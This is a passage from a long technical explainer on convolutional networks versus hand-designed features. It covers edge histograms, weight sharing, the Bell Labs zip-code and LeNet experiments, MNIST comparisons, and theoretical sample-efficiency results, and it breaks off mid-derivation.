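# Why convolutional networks need less hand-designed feature engineering, and where this fails on small or noisy data

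## What features are and what a convolutional layer assumes

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture's pixels and returns a label, such as the digit on an envelope or the animal in a photograph. Programmers write a formula with adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, and a training procedure sets those numbers from labelled examples. A convolutional neural network is a classifier of this kind whose layers slide small arrays of weights across the picture. These networks brought about the 2012 breakthrough in image recognition, and *Convolutional Neural Networks*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, still describes them as a cornerstone of the field alongside a newer design, the vision transformer.

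Convolutional networks differed from most earlier classifiers in where their features came from. A feature is a quantity that a program computes from the input and passes to a classifier or a later layer, such as the strength of a vertical edge at one location. A feature is hand-designed if a person chose its formula before training, and learned if its parameters come from training on data.

### The two-part recogniser

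Most older systems had two parts, a fixed feature extractor followed by a trainable classifier (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998, *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition*). The extractor turned the picture into a short list of numbers that had to be easy to compare and had to change little when the picture changed in ways that do not matter, as when a writer slants a digit. The extractor contained most of the task-specific knowledge and took most of the design work, while the classifier was often general-purpose.

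A classifier can only use the features the extractor gives it. If a 3 and an 8 have the same feature values, training cannot separate them. Accuracy therefore depended largely on the designer's ability to find the right features, as LeCun and colleagues point out, and the designer had to start again for each new problem. Designers had to reduce the pixels to a few features because early learning methods could handle only short inputs and easily separable classes. By the 1990s, cheap computing, large databases and stronger learning methods had made this less necessary.

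A histogram of edge directions gives an idea of the design work. Take a patch of 16 pixels, with 0 for black and 10 for white:

```
 0   0  10  10
 0   0  10  10
 0   0  10  10
10  10  10  10
```

At each of the four inner pixels, the horizontal difference is the right neighbour minus the left one, and the vertical difference is the lower neighbour minus the upper one. At three of the pixels, these differences are 10 and 0, so brightness rises from left to right with a strength of 10 and doesn't change vertically. At the lower-left inner pixel, both differences are 10, so brightness rises diagonally, at 45 degrees, with a strength of √(10² + 10²) ≈ 14.1. We then add each pixel's strength to the bin for its direction, using four bins for 0, 45, 90 and 135 degrees, which gives (30, 14.1, 0, 0). Dividing by the total gives (0.68, 0.32, 0, 0), and the classifier receives these four numbers instead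 of the sixteen pixels.

These features don't change if every pixel gets brighter by the same amount or, because of the division, if the contrast doubles. They no longer record where in the patch each edge was, which helps when edges shift by a pixel but hurts when their position matters.

A person decided all of this in advance. *Histograms of Oriented Gradients for Human Detection* (Dalal and Triggs, 2005) introduced a well-known version of the feature for finding people in photographs. Dalal and Triggs had to experiment to learn which choices mattered, and found that fine-scale differences, narrow direction bins, rather coarse spatial cells and careful contrast normalisation over overlapping blocks were all important. The simple subtraction used above was good enough, according to the University of Washington's lecture slides of the same title, and nine direction bins worked well.

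### What a convolutional layer computes

The obvious alternative is to give the raw pixels to a neural network and let training find the features. In a fully connected network, every unit (a single computed number) takes input from the whole preceding layer. LeCun and colleagues objected to using such a network on images for several reasons. It has a large number of weights, so it needs a large number of training examples. It has no built-in tolerance of shifts, so it would have to learn the same stroke detector separately at every position where the stroke might appear. It also ignores the layout of the image, so reordering the pixels in the same way for every image would not affect the outcome of training.

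A convolutional layer replaces the full set of connections with one small array of weights, the kernel or filter, and applies it at every position. For a picture with pixel values $x$, the output at row $i$ and column $j$ is

$$h_{i,j} = u + \sum_{a=-\Delta}^{\Delta}\ \sum_{b=-\Delta}^{\Delta} K_{a,b}\; x_{i+a,\,j+b}$$

where $K$ is the kernel and $u$ a constant, the bias. With $\Delta = 1$ the kernel covers 3×3 pixels, with $\Delta = 2$ it covers 5×5. The grid of outputs is a feature map, and a layer usually has several kernels and so several maps. (Mathematicians flip the kernel before they call the operation convolution. Since training sets the weights anyway, the flip makes no difference to what the layer can learn.)

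The formula assumes locality and weight sharing. Locality means that each unit depends only on a small neighbourhood of its input. The weights are shared because $K$ and $u$ have no position index, so the same kernel is used at every position.

A one-dimensional example can be worked by hand. The kernel is (−1, 0, 1), the same right-minus-left subtraction used for the histogram. In a network, training would choose these three numbers. The input is a row of eight samples with a bump of height 4. The kernel fits at the six samples that have a neighbour on both sides. In the first row of the table, for example, the output at the second sample is 4 − 0 = 4.

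| Input | Kernel output | Negatives set to zero | Largest value in each half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 0 4 4 0 0 0 0 | 4 4 −4 −4 0 0 | 4 4 0 0 0 0 | 4, 0 |
| 0 0 0 4 4 0 0 0 | 0 4 4 −4 −4 0 | 0 4 4 0 0 0 | 4, 0 |
| 0 0 0 0 4 4 0 0 | 0 0 4 4 −4 −4 | 0 0 4 4 0 0 | 4, 4 |

In each row, the bump moves one step to the right, and the kernel output moves one step with it. This property is called translation equivariance. If $T_v$ is a shift by $v$, a layer $f$ is equivariant when $f(T_v x) = T_v f(x)$. Translation invariance means the output does not change at all, so $f(T_v x) = f(x)$.

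The third column shows the result of a simple nonlinear step, without which a stack of layers would be equivalent to a single linear layer. The last column shows pooling, which replaces a group of neighbouring outputs with one number, here their maximum. Moving the bump by one step does not change the pooled values, but moving it by two changes one of them, so the invariance is only approximate. Taking the maximum over all six outputs would give 4 in every row, so the invariance would be exact as long as the bump stays well inside the frame.

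Pooling deliberately discards information about exact position. In an example from LeCun and colleagues, an image is a seven if it has the end of a horizontal stroke at the upper left, a corner at the upper right and the end of a vertical stroke near the bottom. The exact coordinates of those parts vary from writer to writer, so a classifier that relied on them would do worse. Real networks don't fully match the table, because pooling that skips positions breaks exact equivariance, as Kainz notes in *Deep Learning*.

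Sharing the weights is also the only way to make a linear layer equivariant. Dive into Deep Learning's *From Fully Connected Layers to Convolutions* proves this on an unbounded grid, which has no borders to interfere. If the input is an image with a single bright pixel, the layer's response, leaving the bias aside, gives the weights attached to that pixel. If the pixel moves one step, equivariance requires the response to move one step too, so the weights attached to the second pixel must be a copy of those attached to the first, and so on across the grid. A linear layer that treats a pattern the same way wherever it appears must therefore be a convolution. For a layer from eight samples to eight units, weight sharing cuts 64 free weights to 15, one for each possible offset between input and output. Limiting each unit to inputs at most one step away then cuts the 15 to 3.

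### Counting weights and counting examples

The saving is much larger on images. *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*, by Le Cun, Boser and colleagues, describes an early digit reader from Bell Labs with a 28×28-pixel input plane and 5×5 kernels. A 5×5 kernel fits into that plane at 24×24 positions, so one feature map has 576 units.

| One 24×24 map from a 28×28 input | Calculation | Parameters |
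|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 576 × (784 + 1) | 452,160 |
| Locality only | 576 × (25 + 1) | 14,976 |
| Locality and weight sharing | 25 + 1 | 26 |

The "+ 1" is the bias. The middle row describes a locally connected network, in which each unit takes input only from its own 5×5 window and has its own weights. Locality alone reduces the number of parameters by a factor of about 30, and sharing weights reduces it by a further factor of 576.

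Fewer parameters are worth having because of what they do to the number of examples. The relevant quantity is sample complexity, the number of training examples needed to reach a given error. A network with too much freedom for its data overfits: it does well on the training examples by using accidents of that particular collection, and badly on new ones. LeCun and colleagues give a rule of thumb for the gap between the two error rates,

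$$E_{\text{test}} - E_{\text{train}} \approx k\left(\frac{h}{n}\right)^{\alpha}$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples, $h$ the effective capacity of the network, $k$ a constant and $\alpha$ a number between 0.5 and 1. As far as the gap goes, halving the capacity is worth as much as doubling the examples. But capacity also has to be high enough to fit the training set in the first place, so cutting it eventually costs more than it saves. Nor is capacity the same thing as the number of weights. Nobody should conclude from the table that the convolutional layer needs 17,000 times fewer examples.

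Mori and Weber (2026), in *The role of locality and weight sharing in convolutional neural networks*, worked out how much weight sharing helps in an idealised setting. They trained convolutional and locally connected networks to imitate a fixed convolutional "teacher", with a fresh random input at every step. When the $P$ positions of the input were statistically independent, both networks followed the same learning curve, but the convolutional network followed it exactly $P$ times faster. This is because each example corrects the shared kernel once for every position, but corrects each of the locally connected network's kernels only once.

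Neighbouring pixels in real pictures are far from independent, though, and the result is less clear in that case. With correlated positions and noisy labels, the locally connected network had the lower final error when both networks used the same small learning rate (the size of each correction). After long training, the convolutional network had the lower error only when Mori and Weber tuned the rate for each network separately. Sharing does help, but how much depends on the data.

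### From edges to larger patterns

A 3×3 kernel can respond to an edge but hardly to a face, so convolutional networks stack layers to detect larger patterns. A unit in the second layer reads a 3×3 block of first-layer outputs, each of which depends on 3×3 pixels. These pixel blocks overlap, so the second-layer unit depends on 5×5 pixels. A third layer brings this to 7×7, and every further layer adds two pixels to the width and height. The region of the input that can affect a unit is its receptive field. Pooling makes it grow faster, because after a layer that keeps one value per 2×2 block, each step in the next layer spans two of the original pixels.

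Three stacked 3×3 layers cover the same area of their input as one 7×7 layer, but with fewer weights. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014) compares the two. If every layer has $C$ input maps and $C$ output maps, the stack has $3 \times 9C^2 = 27C^2$ weights and the single layer has $49C^2$, which is 81% more. The stack also has three nonlinear steps instead of one. However, it can represent only those 7×7 patterns that break down into smaller ones. This is a third assumption, hierarchy, and it seems to be a good one for photographs. Simonyan and Zisserman tested one of their networks on ImageNet, a collection with 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. When they replaced each pair of 3×3 layers with a single 5×5 layer covering the same area, the error was 7% higher.

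In practice, a unit in a deep convolutional network uses a smaller, more local part of the image than its nominal receptive field. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) found that the influence of pixels across the field roughly follows a bell curve, and that the region with any real effect fills only a fraction of the field.

### Inductive bias, and a test of it

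Locality, weight sharing and hierarchy make up much of a convolutional network's inductive bias, that is, the assumptions in the architecture and the training procedure that decide how a model generalises beyond its examples. Every learner has some such bias, because a set of labelled pictures never settles by itself what the label of the next picture should be. A formal definition that goes back to the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, and which *Relational inductive biases on attention mechanisms* (2025) restates, makes this explicit. The inductive bias of a learning algorithm $A$ is a minimal set of assumptions $B$ such that its prediction for any input $x$ follows by deduction from $B$, the training data $D$ and $x$ together:

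$$(B \wedge D \wedge x) \vdash A(x, D)$$

Battaglia, Hamrick and colleagues (2018), in *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks*, write that inductive biases usually trade flexibility for lower sample complexity. They also warn that a mismatched bias can worsen performance by ruling out solutions that the task needs. Passport photographs provide a mild example of such a mismatch. A single convolutional layer cannot distinguish an eye from a nostril if the two small patches look alike, even though their height in the picture would distinguish them.

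An experiment in Dive into Deep Learning's *LeNet* isolates the spatial assumptions. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of 28×28 grey pictures of clothing in ten classes, a fully connected network classifies about 87% correctly. LeNet, a simplified version of the last Bell Labs digit network, gets 89 to 90% with less than a third as many parameters. That lead alone is weak evidence, since the two networks also differ in depth and training settings. The experiment then applies one random reordering of the 784 pixel positions to every picture and trains LeNet again. LeNet's accuracy drops to between 85 and 86%, slightly below that of the fully connected network, which the reordering doesn't affect because it never used the order of the pixels. LeNet loses its advantage because neighbouring pixels no longer belong together, even though its number of weights and the information in each picture are unchanged.

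Several of the six first-layer kernels that LeNet learned from the unshuffled pictures have bright columns next to dark ones. This makes them similar to the right-minus-left subtraction in the histogram, although nobody built that subtraction into LeNet.

### Few examples, noise and shortcuts

Even good assumptions leave the kernel values to be learned from data. How well this works depends first on where training starts. Training from scratch begins with random weights and uses only the target data. Pretraining means training first on a large dataset and then reusing the learned features on another task. Simonyan and Zisserman fed features from their ImageNet networks to a linear classifier, without training the networks further, and got excellent results on other image datasets. Reports that a convolutional network "works with little data" often depend on pretraining, and a task with a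 hundred images is not really a small-data problem if the network has already been trained on a million others. *Equivariance and Invariance Inductive Bias for Learning from Insufficient Data* (2022) notes that the popular few-shot setting still requires large external data for pretraining.

With few examples and no pretraining, many different kernels fit the training set about equally well, and some do so by chance. The histogram of edge directions avoids this problem because its formula is fixed before training, so only the classifier that uses it can overfit.

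Noise is a separate problem, and it can affect the inputs or the labels. Input noise is random or systematic corruption of the pixels or signal, while label noise is wrong answers among the training labels. Neither is unusual. The postal digits that Le Cun and colleagues used included many ambiguous and even mislabelled examples, in both the training and test sets, and they considered this normal for real databases. More examples help average out random errors but not systematic ones.

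They also do not remove shortcuts, which are cues that predict the label in the collected data but not where the model will be used. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a toy example with pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. A three-layer fully connected network learned the positions instead of the shapes, so it did well on new pictures with the same arrangement but fell to random guessing when the arrangement changed.

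Geirhos and colleagues add in a footnote that a convolutional network could not take this shortcut, by design. This is true if the network pools over the whole picture before it classifies, but not for a network like LeNet, which feeds its final maps position by position into fully connected layers that can use location. Equivariance also gives no protection against cues unrelated to location. The moons were smaller than the stars, so counting white pixels would have worked just as well on the original pictures.

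Convolutional networks shift design effort from features to architecture rather than eliminating it. Le Cun and colleagues wrote that designing suitable constraints into the architecture takes some effort. The designer no longer specifies which edges or corners to measure, only that useful patterns are local, can appear anywhere and combine into larger ones. The same assumptions can serve for digits, clothing and animals. They help when they fit the data and when the examples, including any used for pretraining, are plentiful and clean enough to determine the weights that the architecture leaves free. How much each assumption contributes is still unclear. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) describes an incomplete theoretical understanding of why convolutional networks outperform fully connected ones, and raises in particular the question of how much of the gain comes from locality alone.

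## Handwritten digits at Bell Labs, 1988 to 1998

Convolutional networks borrowed their layout from biology. From 1959 on, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel described simple cells in the visual cortex of cats, which respond to a line or edge at a particular angle in one small region, and complex cells, which respond to the same line but are less sensitive to its exact position. Kunihiko Fukushima built a layered network on this pattern in 1969 and set its kernels by hand. His neocognitron of 1979 alternated layers of S-cells, which detect local features, with layers of C-cells, which tolerate small shifts. It learned its kernels from the input pictures without using their labels. Backpropagation, the training method that Bell Labs later used, lets the labels influence which features the kernels detect. It works backwards from the output to calculate how a small change in each weight would change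 the error on labelled examples, then adjusts every weight in the direction that reduces the error.

### The 1988 reader and its hand-made kernels

In 1988 a group at Bell Labs built a program to read handwritten digits from US zip codes. The US Postal Service supplied about 10,000 digits from envelopes that had passed through the Buffalo post office. In *Neural Network Recognizer for Hand-Written Zip Code Digits*, Denker, Gardner and colleagues describe the many steps that prepared each digit before any learning began. The program scaled the digit to fit a 20×32 pixel rectangle and sheared it until it stood upright. It then thinned every stroke as far as possible, because pen width doesn't change which digit someone wrote.

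To extract features, Denker and colleagues next drew 49 templates of 7×7 cells that detected lines and the ends of lines, which they knew from Hubel and Wiesel's work matter in biological vision. One template found the right-hand end of a horizontal stroke. It had a few cells in the middle that should contain ink, and around them a horseshoe of cells that must not, so only a stroke that stopped at that point fit. The program compared every template with every position in the picture and recorded where it matched. It then used logical ORs and ANDs to merge the 49 maps into 18, for example by combining the maps from two detectors of right-hand ends. Finally, it reduced each map to a 3×5 grid, which kept only rough positions, so the classifier received 18 × 15 = 270 numbers.

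This was already a convolutional system, except that people had set the values of its 2,401 template cells by hand instead of training them. The program applied local templates at every position, and the coarse grid served the same purpose as pooling.

Denker and colleagues compared three classifiers on these features. A small fully connected network with 40 hidden units (units between input and output) did best, but only after they had improved the preparation and collected a large training set. Before that, neural networks had given "rather mediocre results". The finished system misread about 6% of the digits. When it rejected the 14% with the lowest confidence, it misread 1% of the rest.

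Denker and colleagues also gave the three classifiers raw 256-pixel bitmaps, without thinning or feature extraction, and the error rate rose at least fivefold for all three. They concluded that "a direct adaptive network attack would not succeed" without careful engineering. That was a fair conclusion for the fully connected network they had tried.

### The 1989 network

Yann LeCun joined Bell Labs in October 1988. Within about a year, he and several of the same colleagues had built a network that learned to recognize digits directly from their images. They kept the locality, shared kernels and coarse positions, but dropped the stroke thinning and hand-designed templates and used backpropagation to set every weight.

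Le Cun and colleagues used data from the same Buffalo mail. They trained the network on 7,291 handwritten and 2,549 printed digits, and tested it on another 2,007 handwritten and 700 printed digits. The printed test digits were in fonts that did not occur in training. They shrank each digit to 16×16 grey pixels and placed it in a larger blank field so that the kernels would not run over the edge. The layer sizes and connection rules give the following counts.

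| Layer | Output | Connections | Free parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5×5 kernels | 4 maps of 24×24 | 59,904 | 104 |
| Averaging over 2×2 blocks | 4 maps of 12×12 | 2,880 | 8 |
| 5×5 kernels | 12 maps of 8×8 | 32,768 | 512 |
| Averaging over 2×2 blocks | 12 maps of 4×4 | 960 | 24 |
| Fully connected output | 10 units | 1,930 | 1,930 |
| Total | | 98,442 | 2,578 |

Three quarters of the free parameters are in the last layer, which acts as the classifier. The feature layers have only 648, all learned during training.

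After 30 passes through the training set, which took three days, the network misread 1.1% of the training digits and 3.4% of the test digits. The test figure slightly understates the error rate on handwriting, because the network made no errors on the printed digits. It misread roughly 92 of the 2,007 handwritten ones, or about 4.6%. To reach 1% error on handwriting, the network had to reject 9% of the digits, compared with 14% for the 1988 system.

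The comparison with 1988 isn't exact. The 1989 database was larger, and Le Cun and colleagues chose the rejection thresholds using the test set, which makes the 9% somewhat optimistic. Still, the learned kernels did at least as well as the hand-made ones on the same kind of mail, with much less preparation.

The network also had little room left to improve. Le Cun and colleagues attributed about half of its errors to mistakes in segmentation, the earlier step that cuts a zip code into single digits, and another quarter to wrong labels. The remaining errors, about 23 or 1.1% of the handwritten digits, came from the network itself or from ambiguous writing. Two people who read the same kind of test digits averaged 2.5% errors.

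Le Cun and colleagues arrived at the small number of parameters by experiment. They started from a network with about four times as many and used a pruning method, Optimal Brain Damage, to find which ones it could do without. The earlier network, with 9,760 free parameters, had misread 5.0% of the handwritten test digits. So cutting the parameters by three quarters did no harm and may have helped slightly, although the printed digits in the new training set could also explain the difference.

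### Five networks and 320 training pictures

The zip-code results don't separate the effects of locality and weight sharing. LeCun had tried to do that in a smaller experiment, also published in 1989. He drew twelve examples of each digit with a mouse, on a grid 16 pixels high and 13 wide. He placed each drawing at all four possible horizontal positions in a 16×16 frame, which turned 120 drawings into 480 pictures. He trained five networks on a random 320 of these, 32 per digit, and tested them on the other 160. All five classified every training picture correctly, so the differences below are only in generalisation.

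| Network | Hidden layers | Connections | Free parameters | Test pictures correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net-1 | None | 2,570 | 2,570 | 80.0% |
| Net-2 | One, fully connected | 3,214 | 3,214 | 87.0% |
| Net-3 | Two, locally connected | 1,226 | 1,226 | 88.5% |
| Net-4 | One convolutional, one locally connected | 2,266 | 1,132 | 94.0% |
| Net-5 | Two convolutional | 5,194 | 1,060 | 98.4% |

LeCun took the results as evidence that a network generalises better with fewer free parameters. *Learning and Generalization in Layered Neural Networks*, a Bell Labs paper from the year before (1988), had provided similar evidence. In its simulations of an artificial problem, generalisation improved systematically as the hidden units' receptive fields became smaller. Researchers later proved that such restrictions reduce the number of training examples needed, for tasks constructed for the purpose.

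The parameter count does not predict the scores well. Net-2 has more parameters than Net-1 and scores higher, but Net-3 and Net-5 have nearly the same number and their scores differ by ten percentage points. Restricting connections to local regions without sharing weights, the step from Net-2 to Net-3, raised the score by only 1.5 points. With 160 test pictures, a score near 88% has a standard error of about 2.6 points, so that gain could easily be chance. Nearly all of the reliable gain came with weight sharing, although Net-5 also had over four times as many connections as Net-3, which may have contributed.

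The data were unusually favourable to weight sharing. Horizontal position was the one kind of variation that LeCun added deliberately, and a shared kernel is built to cope with exactly that. The random split made matters worse, because it divided pictures and not drawings. Each test picture had three siblings, the same drawing at other positions. The chance that all three siblings also landed in the test set is

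$$\frac{15}{47}\cdot\frac{14}{46}\cdot\frac{13}{45} \approx 0.03$$

so about 97% of the test pictures had at least one shifted copy in the training set. For the most part, then, the experiment measured whether a network could recognise a drawing it had already seen after the drawing had moved by one to three pixels. It could not measure how well the networks would read a new person's handwriting.

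All five networks, including the fully connected ones, could learn from the same shifted copies. Networks that read handwriting also need to tolerate shifts, since no program centres handwriting perfectly. The ranking is probably right, but the size of the gap is much less certain. Splitting the 120 drawings before shifting them would have given a better estimate of it.

### A larger collection with little variation in position

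In the same year, Gale Martin and James Pittman, at the research consortium MCC in Texas, ran a comparison that avoids this problem. For *Recognizing Hand-Printed Letters and Digits*, they used 40,000 digits from the amount field of real bank checks. A program had already separated the digits and scaled them to 15×24 grey pixels, so the networks did not have to handle large shifts in position. The test set had 4,000 digits, and the training sets ranged from 100 to 35,200.

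They compared three designs with two hidden layers. The fully connected network had 62,210 free parameters, the locally connected one 77,250, and the one with locality and weight sharing only 4,857. The third was only slightly better than the others, with the advantage appearing at relatively small training sizes. It should have been far ahead if the number of parameters determined how many examples a network needs. Martin and Pittman found the same with 8,600 hand-printed capital letters, testing on letters from people who had not contributed to the training set. Varying the number of hidden units made no useful difference either, even though the largest of these networks had more than seven times as many parameters as the smallest.

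These results conflicted with theoretical estimates of the time. In *What Size Net Gives Valid Generalization?*, Baum and Haussler had shown that a network with $W$ weights and $N$ units will almost certainly reach an error of at most $\epsilon$ on new examples if it fits all but a fraction $\epsilon/2$ of a training set whose size is of the order

$$\frac{W}{\epsilon}\log\frac{N}{\epsilon}$$

Baum and Haussler had also shown that with fewer than about $W/\epsilon$ examples, a network will fail to learn some functions. By this estimate, an error of 10% requires ten examples per weight, so Martin and Pittman's largest networks would have needed roughly a million examples, but about 5,000 were enough. Martin and Pittman explained that the estimates cover the hardest function a network might have to learn, and handwriting is much easier than that.

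Martin and Pittman advised spending limited resources on a large, representative training set before experimenting with architectures. This was sound for separated, size-normalised characters, but their experiment could hardly have shown a large benefit from architecture among the best networks. Those networks misread 4% of the digits, and a person who read the same test set misread 3.4%, mainly because the segmentation program had cut some digits badly. When every design is that close to the limit set by the data, their error rates differ little. Martin and Pittman also stopped training at 2 to 3% error on the training set, which limits overfitting and so helps the networks with the most parameters.

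The two results are compatible because weight sharing substitutes for examples of the same stroke in different places. It therefore helps most when position varies widely and the training set is too small to cover that variation. LeCun had few pictures and a lot of variation in position, and found a gap of about ten points between networks with and without sharing. Martin and Pittman had little variation in position, and found a slight gap only with small training sets.

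Martin and Pittman found other reasons to prefer shared kernels. The network learned detectors for lines and edges in particular directions, which made it easier to understand. Denker and colleagues had designed much the same features by hand.

### LeNet-5 and its rivals

By the mid-1990s, the zip-code data no longer met the Bell Labs group's needs. In *Learning Algorithms for Classification*, LeCun, Jackel and colleagues reported that segmentation had made about 2% of the test digits unrecognizable, which limited the accuracy a method could reach. They added that the test set was too small to compare methods reliably at an error rate of 3%.

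In a larger collection from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Census employees had written the training digits and high-school students had written the test digits. Entrants to a NIST competition got below 1% error on held-out digits from the employees but did much worse on the students' digits. The Bell Labs group mixed the two sources, keeping the students in the training set separate from those in the test set. The resulting dataset, MNIST, has 60,000 training digits, and the group tested on 10,000 others. Mixing made the comparison fairer, but it also removed the shift from employees to students that had raised the entrants' error rates.

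The group designed LeNet-5 for this larger dataset. The network has 60,000 free parameters, but its first four layers, which alternate convolution and averaging as in 1989, contain only 1,716 of them. In 1998, LeCun and colleagues compared LeNet-5 with a wide range of other methods. The table shows the main results and the knowledge about handwriting that people supplied to each method, beyond scaling and centring the digits.

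| Method | Knowledge supplied by people | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | None | 12.0% |
| Nearest neighbour | None | 5.0% |
| Nearest neighbour | Slant removed | 2.4% |
| Fully connected, 300 hidden units | None | 4.7% |
| Fully connected, 300 hidden units | Distorted copies | 3.6% |
| Fully connected, 300 hidden units | Slant removed | 1.6% |
| Support vector machine | None | 1.1 to 1.4% |
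| Tangent distance | Distortions built into the distance | 1.1% |
| Virtual support vectors | Altered copies of key examples | 1.0%, later 0.8% |
| LeNet-1 (the 1989 design) | Architecture | 1.7% |
| LeNet-5 | Architecture | 0.95% |
| LeNet-5 | Architecture and distorted copies | 0.8% |
| Three LeNet-4 networks combined | Architecture and distorted copies | 0.7% |

These figures are uncertain by about 0.1 percentage points, so LeNet-5 and the best version of virtual support vectors are tied. Tangent distance is about 0.15 points behind LeNet-5 trained without distorted copies. The group estimated human error at 0.2%.

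Tangent distance is a good example of an invariance that people designed. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives a new digit the label of the most similar training digit, and the usual measure of similarity adds up the squared pixel differences. That measure treats a small shift as a large change. Patrice Simard and his co-workers therefore calculated how each pixel changes when a digit shifts, rotates, changes size, skews, is squeezed or gets thicker strokes. If the columns of $T_x$ hold these changes for picture $x$, and those of $T_y$ hold them for $y$, the tangent distance is

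$$d(x,y)=\min_{a,b}\ \lVert (x+T_x a)-(y+T_y b)\rVert$$

The formula minimizes over the amounts $a$ and $b$ of each distortion, so both pictures can deform a little towards each other before the comparison.

Shifting a single row of pixels sideways shows the effect. Let $x$ be 0 0 2 4 2 0 0 0 and let $y$ be the same bump one step to the right, 0 0 0 2 4 2 0 0. The ordinary distance between them is √(4 + 4 + 4 + 4) = 4. Each entry of $T_x$ is half the difference between the sample's right and left neighbours (right minus left), which gives 0 1 2 0 −2 −1 0 0. $T_y$ comes from the same calculation on $y$. The best combination of shifts reduces the distance to about 1.3. Some distance remains because the formula replaces the true path of the moving bump with a straight line.

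A support vector machine, like a fully connected network, makes no use of the order of the pixels, as LeCun and colleagues pointed out. It separates two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest margin, and classifies a new digit by comparing it with selected training digits, the support vectors. Trained on 60,000 examples, it still came within half a percentage point of LeNet-5's error rate. To add knowledge about distortions, Bernhard Schölkopf's virtual version also trains on altered copies of the support vectors, which closed the remaining gap. It needed about twice the computation of an ordinary support vector machine, which already took some 14 million multiplications and additions per digit. Compressing the virtual version reduced the count to 650,000, about 60% more than LeNet-5 needs, with an error rate of 1.1%.

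Correcting slant with a formula that shears each digit upright cut the fully connected network's error from 4.7% to 1.6%, slightly below that of the 1989 convolutional design. Training the same network on extra distorted examples, some of them slanted, only cut its error to 3.6%. When a designer knows exactly which variation is irrelevant and has a reliable formula for removing it, the formula can reduce error more than many extra examples do.

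LeCun and colleagues presented their paper as evidence that learning from pixels can replace hand-crafted feature extraction. The MNIST comparison supports this only indirectly, because they restricted it to methods that work directly on pixels. None of the competing methods used edge histograms or stroke detectors like those of 1988. The step from the 1988 reader to the 1989 network remains more direct evidence, though their data differed. The MNIST comparison does show that a convolutional architecture was among the best ways of using knowledge about shapes, with moderate computation, and that other methods did almost as well with this much data.

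The case for using LeNet-5 was stronger outside the benchmark. Segmenting real handwriting leaves stray marks and badly placed digits, and LeCun and colleagues estimated that LeNet-5 could still read characters after a twofold change in size, a vertical shift of half the character's height or a rotation of 30 degrees. They trained another copy on digits in which each pixel had a 10% chance of being inverted, and showed that it could read some very noisy characters. These were selected examples without error rates, so they show that the network could read such characters, but not how often.

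### What people still designed

The architecture itself took years of work. LeCun and colleagues describe getting from LeNet-1 to LeNet-5 through a series of experiments, guided by training and test errors and by a study of the mistakes. Some choices were as detailed as which maps to connect. In LeNet-5's second convolutional layer, the designers used a hand-written table to connect 15 of the 16 maps to only some of the six maps below, so that different maps would learn different features.

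The designers even drew the targets for the output. For each class, they fixed a stylised 7×12 drawing of the character, which is why the last hidden layer has 84 units. Training pushed those units towards the drawing for the correct class. The drawings were of little use for single digits, but they were meant for full text, where a capital O and a zero would get similar codes and a later program could use the context to choose between them.

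The distorted copies also relied on human knowledge. LeCun and colleagues added 540,000 altered digits to the 60,000 originals by shifting, scaling, squeezing and shearing them at random. They had to decide which changes could be made without turning one digit into another, and how large those changes could be, since too much rotation would make a 6 look like a 9. The copies reduced LeNet-5's errors by about a sixth. Tests with 15,000, 30,000 and 60,000 original digits suggested that more real data would also have helped.

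Size normalisation can cause errors, because a program that enlarges every separate mark to a standard size can make a stray speck look like a 1. For bank checks, the group therefore normalised the height of the whole amount field and relied on the network to handle digits of different sizes within it.

Segmentation remained the hardest part to replace. The standard method looked for likely cuts, such as places where a vertical line would cross little ink, and deliberately proposed more cuts than necessary. The recogniser then scored the pieces, and a search chose the best sequence. The bank-check reader that NCR installed in back offices from June 1996 used LeNet-5 in this way. Its programs for finding the amount field and cutting it into characters came from an earlier, hand-tuned reader. When its developers trained the whole system together on a few thousand checks, they adjusted only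 LeNet-5's last layer and a few scaling factors. By 2001 the system was reading an estimated 20 million checks a day, about a tenth of all those written in the United States.

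## Constructed tasks where the saving in examples can be proved

Theorists invent tasks to measure how many examples an architecture saves. They choose a rule, label random inputs with it, and work out how many labelled examples a given kind of network needs to answer correctly on new ones. Handwritten digits are poorly suited to this because nobody knows the exact rule that links pixels to digits, and position, stroke width and preparation all vary at once.

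A wide enough fully connected network can imitate every convolutional network by setting the weights for distant pixels to zero and using the same kernel at every position. Li, Zhang and Arora (2020), in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?*, conclude that the difference in sample efficiency cannot come from what the two networks can compute. An unrestricted training algorithm could build the convolutional network inside the fully connected one and would need no extra examples. Any provable gap must therefore come from the architecture together with the training algorithm used in practice, which is some form of gradient descent that starts from random weights and reduces the error in small steps.

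The number of parameters doesn't explain the difference either. In *Computational Separation Between Convolutional and Fully-Connected Networks*, Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2020) trained networks of many sizes on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The convolutional networks clearly outperformed the others regardless of the number of parameters.

### Rotated inputs

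Li and colleagues start from a symmetry of fully connected networks. A picture with $d$ pixels is a list of $d$ numbers, and so a point in $d$-dimensional space. An orthogonal transformation rotates or reflects that space without changing lengths or angles. Rotating the space generally mixes the pixel values together, rather than turning the picture on its side. For example, if two pixels have brightness $a$ and $b$, a rotation by 45 degrees replaces them with $(a-b)/\sqrt2$ and $(a+b)/\sqrt2$. A rotation that mixes all the pixels of a photograph generally makes it look like static, although the reverse rotation would restore it.

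A fully connected network learns from the static just as well as from the photographs. To see why, let $A$ be the matrix of first-layer weights, so that the first layer computes $Ax$ for a picture $x$, and let $U$ be an orthogonal transformation. Now train a second network on the rotated pictures $Ux$, starting from the weights $AU^\top$. Its first layer computes

$$AU^\top Ux = Ax$$

because $U^\top U$ is the identity. From that layer on, the two networks contain the same numbers and make the same errors. The gradient for the first layer is a sum over the examples, $\Delta=\sum_i \delta_i x_i^\top$, where $\delta_i$ holds the error signals that backpropagation delivers to the first layer's units. With rotated pictures it becomes

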